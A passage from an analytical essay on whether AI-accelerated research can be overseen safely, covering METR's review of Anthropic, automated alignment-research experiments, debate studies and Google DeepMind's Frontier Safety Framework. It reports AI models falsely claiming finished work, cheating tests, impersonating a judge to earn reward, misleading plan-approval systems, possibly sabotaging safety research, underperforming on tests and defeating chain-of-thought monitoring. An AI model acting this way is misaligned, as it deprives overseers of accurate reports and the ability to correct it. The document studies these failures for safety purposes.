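In May, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

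The case for an acceleration is weaker without the unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged. The difference matters for Google DeepMind's assumptions because a one-off step could be a jump relative to inputs, while a feedback loop would produce a lasting rise in the rate. The newer internal models support a lasting rise, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

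Outsiders can't verify much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreement among METR's staff. The newsletter Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, points out that the assessment relies on Anthropic's private index rather than the better-known public one, on which frontier progress has been fairly steady since 2024.

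That steadiness doesn't refute METR, since the public index leaves out unreleased models. The index also tracks the best model from any company, so one company could speed up for some time before the frontier did. Still, the evidence for a twofold acceleration comes from a single company.

In METR's interviews and polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet METR estimated that progress was only about twice as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and progress also depends on things other than staff productivity, such as computation for experiments. METR's estimate also covers a longer period, so the newest model may not have had time to affect it much.

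Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he noted METR's finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement, so METR's view is hard to weigh.

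### Testing continuity with these figures

If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast but growth in training computation has not sped up, the continuity assumption implies that some other input is growing faster. Research effort is the obvious candidate. To check this, Anthropic would need to estimate how much work its AI systems did and how much more capable that work should have made its models, and it has much of the data to do so. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

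Making such an estimate from OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would require knowing how much an agent's day contributes compared with a researcher's, which OpenAI does not say. The table uses three possible values and assumes, as in the worked example, that each doubling of research input adds 10 points of capability. It compares the company with one that has the same staff and no agents, and ignores limits on computation.

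| Value of an agent's day, in researcher-days | Total effort compared with no agents | Expected gain in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 2.6 times | 14 points |
| 1 | 4.1 times | 20 points |

For the same recorded hours, a gain of 15 points would be far above trend if an agent's day counts as a tenth of a researcher's, but below trend if the two count equally. OpenAI would therefore have to decide how much an agent's day counts before seeing the gain.

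A controlled experiment that compared the same researchers working with and without AI would help to establish how much AI speeds up their work. METR thinks such an experiment would be extremely informative but hard to organise, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It would have to be repeated as models improved, because an estimate made with one model could be too low for the next.

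## Whether AI-assisted safety research can keep pace

If AI speeds up capability research, Google DeepMind's plan works only if safety research speeds up too. Shah and colleagues expect AI to take over safety work in stages. At first it would assist human researchers, who would then hand it harder and harder tasks. They believe AI will eventually have to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety". They think the handover will be a time of elevated risk, when people will need efficient ways to check safety research they did not do themselves.

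Shah and colleagues think safety research will keep up with capability research, at least for a while. In the near term, they expect AI to speed up tasks such as implementing experiments, creating datasets and building the reward models that score a model's behaviour during training. Safety and capability researchers both do these tasks, so AI should speed up both kinds of research "at roughly similar rates".

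Shah and colleagues find it hard to predict whether safety or capability research will benefit more from AI in the longer term. If capability research benefits much more, companies may need to invest more in applying AI to safety, but they don't specify how.

Speeding up tasks that capability and safety research share may not accelerate both equally, because those tasks may take up more of one group's time than the other's. If coding and data work made up 80% of capability research but only 50% of safety research, and AI made this work ten times as fast, capability research would go 3.6 times as fast as before and safety research 1.8 times. These percentages are invented, as Shah and colleagues don't give real ones. Even equal acceleration would only preserve the present balance, so a company with too little safety research today would still have too little.

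### Reviews that get faster

In the worked example, each doubling of research input took 30% less time than the last, while the safety review always took three months. The table shows what happens if AI also shortens the review, by either 15% or 30% with each doubling.

| Doubling | Length in months | Review in months, 15% shorter each time | Review in months, 30% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|
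| First | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Fifth | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Eighth | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Ninth | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.17 |

If reviews shorten by 30% with each doubling, they always take a quarter of the available time. If they shorten by only 15%, they take more than half of the available time in the fifth doubling and almost all of it in the eighth. From the ninth on, they take longer than the doubling itself.

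The slower improvement still lets the company review its models through another 40 points of capability after the fifth doubling, when a fixed three-month review stopped fitting. But at this pace, those 40 points take only about seven months.

A review also falls behind if AI can't shorten one part of it. Suppose people need a month to read the results, while AI shortens the other two months of work by the full 30% each time. The review no longer fits at the eighth doubling. To keep up, the whole review would have to take about five days by the ninth doubling, so AI would have to do nearly all of it.

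### Google DeepMind's portfolio and OpenAI's aim

In 2022, OpenAI made automating alignment research the focus of its safety plan. Shah and colleagues agree that companies should automate this work where they can, but see automation as a way to speed up the research rather than as the main goal.

Filan asked Albanie about this difference, citing *The Checklist*, a blog post by Sam Bowman of Anthropic that treats today's safety work mainly as preparation for automating safety work. Google DeepMind's paper says this is not its primary aim. Filan thought the plan still relied very heavily on automated safety research, given how much safety work AI would have to do in a fast acceleration.

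Albanie replied that this approach was implicit in the plan. He said Google DeepMind currently has a more diversified research portfolio but would concentrate on automated safety research if AI development sped up a lot.

The two plans differ mainly in what researchers do before an acceleration. A portfolio protects Google DeepMind if automated safety research proves unreliable, or if AI progress is slow enough for people to do the work. The drawback is that the company might switch to automated researchers only once progress was fast, when it would have the least time to evaluate their work. It could reduce this risk by testing them early.

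### Why bootstrapping needs an aligned model

Bootstrapping goes further than automating individual tasks, because each generation of AI would take over the job of aligning the next.

Google DeepMind has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model. The second, in case that fails, is to stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, for example by monitoring it and restricting its access to tools. Shah and colleagues say that only success at the first makes bootstrapping possible. An aligned model would "try its best" to align its successor. A misaligned model under tight control might still do the research poorly or sabotage it, even if it did no severe harm. Reviewers could easily miss the sabotage because they would have no established results to compare the research with.

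Each handover could also go wrong. If each model had a 95% chance of aligning its successor, ten handovers in a row would succeed only about 60% of the time. The chance of success at each handover might rise as the models became better researchers, or fall as their work became harder to check. Faster progress would also mean more handovers each year.

Albanie acknowledged that bootstrapping faces many significant challenges, and this was one reason he thought a company might be unable to justify going on.

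### Automated researchers on measurable problems

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether its models, which were already helping to develop their successors, could also help alignment researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field clearly needs this help because it has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They built agents to study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. Jan Leike, the first author of OpenAI's 2022 plan, is a co-author.

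*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks, which trick a model into answering harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model.

Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and ran it for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the retrained model on three to five safety benchmarks and disqualified it if its general capabilities had dropped significantly. The agents shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions or an extra benchmark that Chen and colleagues held back to check whether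 the fixes worked more widely.

For each of the ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method improved the model's result on the held-back benchmark. Their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every test with Petri, a tool that audits a model through simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, proposed ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. On deception, agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while people closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

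This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human participants couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 attempts. When scores are noisy, the best of 150 is likely to be partly luck. The strongest researchers at frontier laboratories might also have done better than these participants.

But each agent cost only about $4 an hour in AI use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents could work for 48 hours for the price of about six and a half hours of one researcher's time, not counting the cost of the chips. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

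AI can already speed up some safety research a great deal. But these problems had quick, clear feedback, and so do many problems in capability research. Chen and colleagues warn that harder alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. In 48 hours, an agent can complete at most 96 half-hour training runs but only one two-day run. They therefore think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, which would contradict Google DeepMind's expectation that the two will improve at similar rates.

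The work's title also became more cautious. It was originally *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

In a test closer to bootstrapping, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the early version's score in a Petri audit of all ten problems to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

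The result is striking for so little data, but it doesn't come close to showing that bootstrapping works. The two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some training with alignment-related data. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer the independent check it had been in the main experiment.

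### Problems whose solutions are hard to check

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated safety research could fail badly even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. They worry that a company could release a misaligned model because of a convincing but incorrect safety assessment.

Tasks can be crisp, such as proving a theorem, or fuzzy, with no clear standard of success. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, so people can't reliably supervise the work.

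Capability researchers can usually train a model, measure it on a benchmark and try again. Safety researchers can't release a dangerous model to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results mean for the model they care about. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capability research.

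If they are right, the tasks that safety and capabilities research share are the easy ones to automate, and safety research has more hard tasks left over. AI might also appear to speed up both fields equally while introducing many mistakes into safety research that nobody notices.

Human researchers make mistakes too, and whole fields have been wrong for decades. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch, for several reasons:

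- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AI systems make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, which reviewers may not think to look for.
- AI systems can produce research faster than people can review it carefully.
- Some solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow.
- Copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

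Current models sometimes misreport their own work. On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but the errors they would miss matter most for this argument.

Shared mistakes are a particular problem when a company combines many studies into one safety assessment. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing that a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all fail when it is false, they will all miss the scheming at least 10% of the time, and adding more studies that rest on the same assumption can't reduce the chance below that.

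Chen's agents did tend to propose similar ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used the same general kind of training. The range of ideas narrowed slightly over time while the scores kept rising. This similarity did no obvious harm on benchmarks, where a separate program measured the result. It would matter more if people had to decide whether ten similar studies should count as ten pieces of evidence.

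Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on later work to correct its mistakes, as most sciences do, because a company might release a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. Automated researchers would therefore have to get hard judgements right the first time, and the paper describes two ways to train them for it. A company could train them on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over, but it would struggle to confirm that it had. Or it could use AI to help people judge the hard tasks, as Google DeepMind proposes. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current methods are enough, partly because these have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses.

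Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He proposes using AI to do a huge amount of empirical alignment research, including on better ways to evaluate AI's work and detect scheming. Researchers could then use those improvements to check work that is harder to judge. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that even empirical work involves many fuzzy choices. An agent that searches for bad behaviour, for instance, has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

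The experiments so far support Carlsmith's starting point more than the later steps. Chen's agents were good at improving scores, but people had chosen the problems and the benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents doing open-ended research abandoned good ideas after weak tests, the kind of poor judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

### Tests of debate

Google DeepMind hopes that amplified oversight will let people keep judging work they could not evaluate alone. One method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a less capable judge decides who is right. The judge does not have to find a flaw unaided, because one of the debaters has a reason to point it out.

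In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), including Shah, tested whether debate could stop a model from learning to fool its judge. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

In ordinary training, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In debate training, it also played a critic that attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times, and the solver and critic split the reward according to the votes.

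Without a critic, the model soon learned to cheat. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and held steady, whereas without one it peaked at 72.6% and then fell. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak without a critic and that model. Kenton and colleagues think the steadiness matters more than the extra two points, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had started to fall and training should stop.

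The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate with long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

Convincing the judge of the truth was also hard. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, even though it could learn to recognise correct solutions.

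Debate also takes time, which is a drawback if safety work is to keep pace. The model needed more training steps to reach its best accuracy, partly because it spent half of its training as the critic. A model that stays honest might be worth the extra training, but a company in a hurry could be tempted to skip debate.

Kenton and colleagues have not yet tested debate on tasks without checkable answers, where Google DeepMind would need it most. A plausible but wrong argument about a value judgement may be much harder to expose than an error in algebra.

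Other studies suggest that debate doesn't help every judge. Kenton and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without special training helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that a more cooperative method beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions with weaker AI judges.

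People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and the judges chose between two statements. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while talking to a single AI adviser did not help. When several people judged the same debate and their votes were weighted, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%.

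These are real gains, but 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two choices. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could have been due to chance.

If this pattern holds, it complicates Google DeepMind's plan, because human judges gain the most from debate but are the part of the process that AI can't easily speed up.

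### Saving people's time

A company could ask people to judge only the cases where their judgment improves accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6% correctly. Using the human votes only for the roughly 15% of sentences on which the AI was least confident raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving the raters relevant search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

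This method saves a lot of human work and improves the results, but it depends on the AI knowing when it is likely to be wrong. Raters relied too much on the AI when they could see its verdict and explanation, and even the search results stopped helping them as they gained experience. A company would therefore have to keep retesting its method, which takes time.

The gain may not carry over to other tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people across eight datasets. On average, combined human and AI judgements were little more accurate than whichever was better alone. People with AI help also corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. That is a bad sign for oversight, since people are kept involved largely to catch the AI's errors.

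### Research by a model that may be misaligned

All these methods become harder to trust if the AI doing the research has harmful goals. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of this by telling the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, and sometimes it gave itself away by mentioning the instruction. Training then taught it to ignore the instruction, because correct solutions earned more reward. This shows that training can override a prompt, but not that debate would correct a goal that a model had learned earlier and was trying to hide. Kenton and colleagues leave that question for future work.

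Chen and colleagues looked for cheating in all 1,601 methods their agents proposed and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the system that approved its plans. They detected no cheating in the methods they reported as their best.

But the 2.4% figure includes only the cheating they caught, and they say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The system that reviewed the agents' code ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. If copies of a model share blind spots, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, this system could miss the same things the agents miss.

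Still, the experiment suggests that a company could get some useful safety research from a model it doesn't trust. A separate program scored every fix, and the agents had no access to the held-back test. Shah and colleagues' claim that only an aligned model makes bootstrapping possible is therefore most convincing for research that nobody can score this way. Even with such scoring, a misaligned model could fix everything the benchmarks measure and leave its successor's other faults alone.

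## Google DeepMind's tests for automated research and its rules for stopping

Albanie's answer to the calendar-time problem was that a company can measure how good its models are at AI research and stop if its safeguards fall behind. Google DeepMind's rules for doing this are in its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

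### Four versions in two years

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, becoming the third frontier AI company with such a framework, according to the independent analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. That version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). The company added deceptive alignment in version 2.0, two months before Shah and colleagues published their paper. In version 3.0, published in September 2025, it tightened its definitions and promised to decide explicitly whether a risk was acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025).

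Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated 17 April 2026. Like earlier versions, it is built around critical capability levels. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so. Version 3.1 also introduced lower levels, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

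Automated research is unusual in the framework because it does no direct harm. Google DeepMind includes it because it could reduce society's ability to manage every other AI risk, including misuse, misalignment and the structural risks that Shah and colleagues left out of their plan.

### The two levels for AI research

A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI, at about the same total cost as the team.

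A model can reach the acceleration level only after it has sped up AI progress, measured in calendar time, and someone then has to establish that the model was responsible. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much progress at the company had sped up.

Google DeepMind also gives no figure for "substantially". Anthropic's threshold includes a figure, and it was still unclear whether Anthropic's models had crossed it. Without a figure, it would be even harder to tell whether a model had crossed Google DeepMind's threshold.

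The automation level is about research effort, and the company could test for it before putting a model to work. But the bar is very high, because "any team" most naturally means every team, including the one whose work is hardest to automate. A model that could do the whole job of nine teams out of ten would still be below the level, although the company's research effort could already have surged. Only the acceleration level would then apply, and only after the surge had sped up progress.

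For each capability level, the company recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights from theft, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation. It sets the higher level for automation because anyone with enough computing power who stole a fully automated researcher could reach far more dangerous capabilities "in a short amount of time". It recommends less protection for acceleration partly because it expects the speed-up to come from whole systems of models and working methods, which a thief would not get by copying the weights.

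Google DeepMind can judge these levels by how much its own research has sped up, as well as by test scores, because it doesn't expect anyone to work harder than it does at using its models for AI research. With most other dangerous capabilities, outsiders may work harder to draw them out of a model than the company did in its tests. A fair test of continuity would also require the company's internal records of this speedup.

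### How often the company tests

In the 2024 version, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective computation and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Fine-tuning can add a lot of capability with little computation, so a schedule based on computation alone could miss the gain.

The two intervals behave differently in the earlier worked example. If effective computation stands in for the example's research input, a sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, which adds 26 points of capability.

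| Test at each sixfold increase | Month | Months since the last test | Points gained since the last test | Points gained in the last three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23.8 | 23.8 | 26 | 5 |
| Second | 33.6 | 9.8 | 26 | 11 |
| Third | 37.5 | 3.8 | 26 | 22 |
| Fourth | 39.0 | 1.5 | 26 | 39 |

Under the sixfold rule, tests become more frequent as progress speeds up, without anyone having to notice the acceleration or change the schedule. Tests every three months would catch much smaller gains for most of the example, but by the end a model could gain 39 points between tests.

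This affects how much warning the company needs. The company sets an alert threshold below each critical level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it reaches that level. With the sixfold rule, a margin of 26 points is always enough. With tests every three months, the same margin is more than enough at first but too small by month 39, when a model could score below the alert threshold on one test and well above the critical level on the next.

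The 2024 version had both intervals, and they made up for each other's weaknesses. The two-year wait for the first test under the sixfold rule would have been far too long, but the three-month rule would have covered at least the progress from fine-tuning. Late in an acceleration, the sixfold rule would have triggered tests more often than every three months.

Neither interval would have made the tests themselves faster, and the last two tests in the table are only six weeks apart. The sixfold rule also depends on a very uncertain estimate of algorithmic progress. A company whose estimate was too low would test too late without realising it.

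Version 3.1 has neither interval. The company now carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google, except for some small, low-risk releases. It repeats the full assessment for a later version of the same model only if that version is substantially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier case for the model's safety. To find out, the company checks various versions as they finish post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning, and may run lighter forms of the tests.

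Google DeepMind says it "may" test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if progress becomes too fast for its safety buffer. This is close to what Albanie described to Filan. But people would have to notice the acceleration and decide to respond, whereas the sixfold rule would have brought the next test forward automatically. The glossary also puts alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, which leaves little room for delay.

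A schedule tied to releases tightens when releases speed up, and Google's releases have become more frequent. In Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the entries for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are dated 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. The first gap is nine weeks, and the next two are about three weeks each. The company then released four Gemini 4 models in roughly seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

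However, the number of releases is a business decision and a poor measure of progress. A company could make most of its progress with models it uses only internally, and those models are likely to automate its research first. Google DeepMind can test a model at any point in its development, and says it does so "as appropriate", but only an external release requires a full assessment.

The only fixed interval left is for reviewing the framework itself, at least once a year. The company promises an earlier review if it has good reason to think the framework has become inadequate. In the worked example, models gain 10 points in the first year, 16 in the second and 39 in the third.

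### Results for Gemini models

No Gemini model has reached either research level, according to the results Google DeepMind has published for its main releases.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, the set of research tasks that Shah and colleagues had suggested. According to the AI Agent Index, the company concluded that the model had reached neither of the research levels, then called autonomy and uplift. RE-Bench measures whether a model can do research tasks, which is relevant to automation, but it doesn't measure whether the company's progress has become faster, as the acceleration level requires.

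Google DeepMind published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's results under the framework. Mowshowitz complained in his review, *Gemini 3*, that the report repeatedly withheld important information or made it hard to understand, though he didn't think the model itself posed a frontier safety problem.

Gemini 4 Argon came out in October 2026 with a much longer report. For the first time, the company included an overall assessment of how far AI had automated machine-learning research within Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives two findings:

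- There was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".
- AI was automating some components of the research, but people remained involved.

Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the executive summary, in which the company says it cannot rule out that Argon, without mitigations, is approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also cannot rule out that Argon is approaching the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, at which a model might get around basic oversight. It does not list either of the research levels.

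The Turkish technology site Tamindir reports some of the figures behind the assessment in *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*. According to the site, AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's code, but only 11.9% of code changes in September 2026 involved very little human work. If people still had to guide or write the other 88%, the company was a long way from automating every research team. The figures are weaker evidence of how much AI was accelerating research, because supervised agents can speed it up too.

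A few weeks later, however, Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was partly responsible for the Gemini 4 models' better quality and faster release, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) adds that in parts of the research process, models now test hypotheses, train experimental models and evaluate the results by themselves. AI agents directly control some of the computing power set aside for Gemini, and the company intends to give them more.

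Both accounts could be true. AI could have helped noticeably without having a "significant" effect on the whole research process, or its contribution could have grown after the company collected its data. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speed-up, and he also credited investments the company made six or seven months earlier.

The acceleration level is meant to detect whether AI has made Google's models improve faster. Without a figure for "substantially", outsiders can't tell how far Google DeepMind is from reaching that level. The company also has reasons to describe the same facts differently to customers and to people worried about safety.

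Test results may be getting less reliable too. Mowshowitz notes that Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models, though the evidence on how much this affects its results is mixed. A model that deliberately did badly on a research test could appear to be safely below the automation level. Google DeepMind's records of its own research would help, because they might show that a model holding back in tests was still useful in everyday work.

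### What a critical level would stop

If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. In most cases, the plan would mainly add safeguards. If the company decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

Reaching one of the research levels has stricter consequences, which depend on what the company wants to do with the model:

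| Use of the model | Safety case and approval required? | Adequate security for the weights required? |
|---|---|---|
| Release outside Google | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk use inside Google | Yes | Yes |
| Further development | No | Yes |

The last row matters most for an acceleration. Google DeepMind states that its requirement to reduce the risk through deployment safeguards does not apply to "further development". So if a model reached the automation level and failed to get approval for any use, the company could still train it further or train a more capable successor. The weights would have to be secure, but Google DeepMind does not say in the framework that work would stop if they weren't.

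Even so, the rules could slow the feedback loop considerably. The glossary lists automating machine-learning research as an example of high-risk internal use. If the company applied its rules strictly, a model at either research level could not take over more of that research until somebody had approved a safety case for it. People could keep developing AI in the meantime, but without their most capable automated researcher.

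This works better for automation than for acceleration. A model reaches the acceleration level only after people have used it to speed up AI research, so the risky use begins before the safety case is compulsory. The company could avoid this by preparing a safety case when it gets an alert, and the framework allows it to apply safeguards early "where appropriate".

The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness covers some of the gap. Once a model reaches it, Google DeepMind regularly assesses the risk from misalignment, including in high-risk internal uses, and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. One such safeguard is monitoring the model's chain of thought, which the company calls one of its most effective techniques. Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often defeat this monitoring when motivated, although doing so makes the model worse at hard tasks.

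The framework applies a version of Albanie's stopping rule to the release and use of models, but not to their development. Shah and colleagues need it to cover development too, because their safeguards are meant only for the next few steps in scale. A company that keeps training while it waits for approval may have a model beyond those steps before it finishes the safety case for the current one.

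### Who decides, and what rivals change

Google DeepMind says that "the appropriate governance function" decides whether to approve a model, but does not say who that is. Its one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating problems. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

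Google DeepMind says it may involve outside experts and governments where appropriate. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities. The contents of the Argon report list independent external testing under each of the three kinds of misuse, but not under the assessment of the research levels. An outside check like METR's at Anthropic would add the most to that assessment, because the research levels depend most heavily on internal evidence.

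Mowshowitz sees the same pattern across the industry, with companies increasingly running a range of tests and then making an overall judgement. He thinks this approach works if they have a strong safety culture and fails completely if they only want to look safe. He considers the three leading laboratories' decisions reasonable so far, but says none of the three is willing to commit to anything.

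The company admits that the science of assessing AI risk is immature, and an overall judgement has advantages over a rigid rule, which could stop harmless work or let a dangerous model through if it were based on a bad test. But a judgement is easier to bend than a rule, and the people making it would be under the most pressure during an acceleration, when the company would lose more progress per week by stopping than at any time before.

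Kavukcuoglu has said that Google will never entirely give up human oversight, for fear of losing control of a superintelligence, according to Xataka. Keeping to this would limit how fast the loop could run. But the framework doesn't set a minimum amount of human involvement in research, and approving hundreds of experiments a day without reading them would still count as involvement.

Google DeepMind's rules for deciding whether to release a model that could help people do harm take into account what other public models can do. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weak safeguards, the company reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. That may be true of any single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

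Google DeepMind does not list rivals' models among the factors it considers when judging deployment safeguards for the research levels. This makes sense, because a misaligned model doing research inside Google would be no less dangerous if another company had one too. Rivals can still affect the security requirement, because Google DeepMind may accept less than the recommended level if its protection matches or exceeds what others give to similar models.

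Google DeepMind argues that its recommended security levels will do little good unless the whole field adopts them, and it stresses this for the automation level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies, so there is some shared basis for wider adoption. Even if no other company followed, Google DeepMind's security would still protect its own automated researcher from theft. Society would benefit less, though, because a thief could steal a less protected model of similar ability.

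## Outside criticism of the pairing

Google DeepMind's rules leave the decision to stop mostly to the company's judgement, and the company expects no large jumps in capability. In *On Google's Safety Plan* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for publishing its assumptions. He strongly agreed that AI may speed up its own development, but he objected to the continuity assumption, which he called "scary as all hell".

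Mowshowitz gives some weight to the history of technology and the effects of competition, but they don't make him confident that AI will progress without jumps. He thinks it's fine to plan mostly for that case, as long as somebody also plans for jumps.

### Jumps seen from outside

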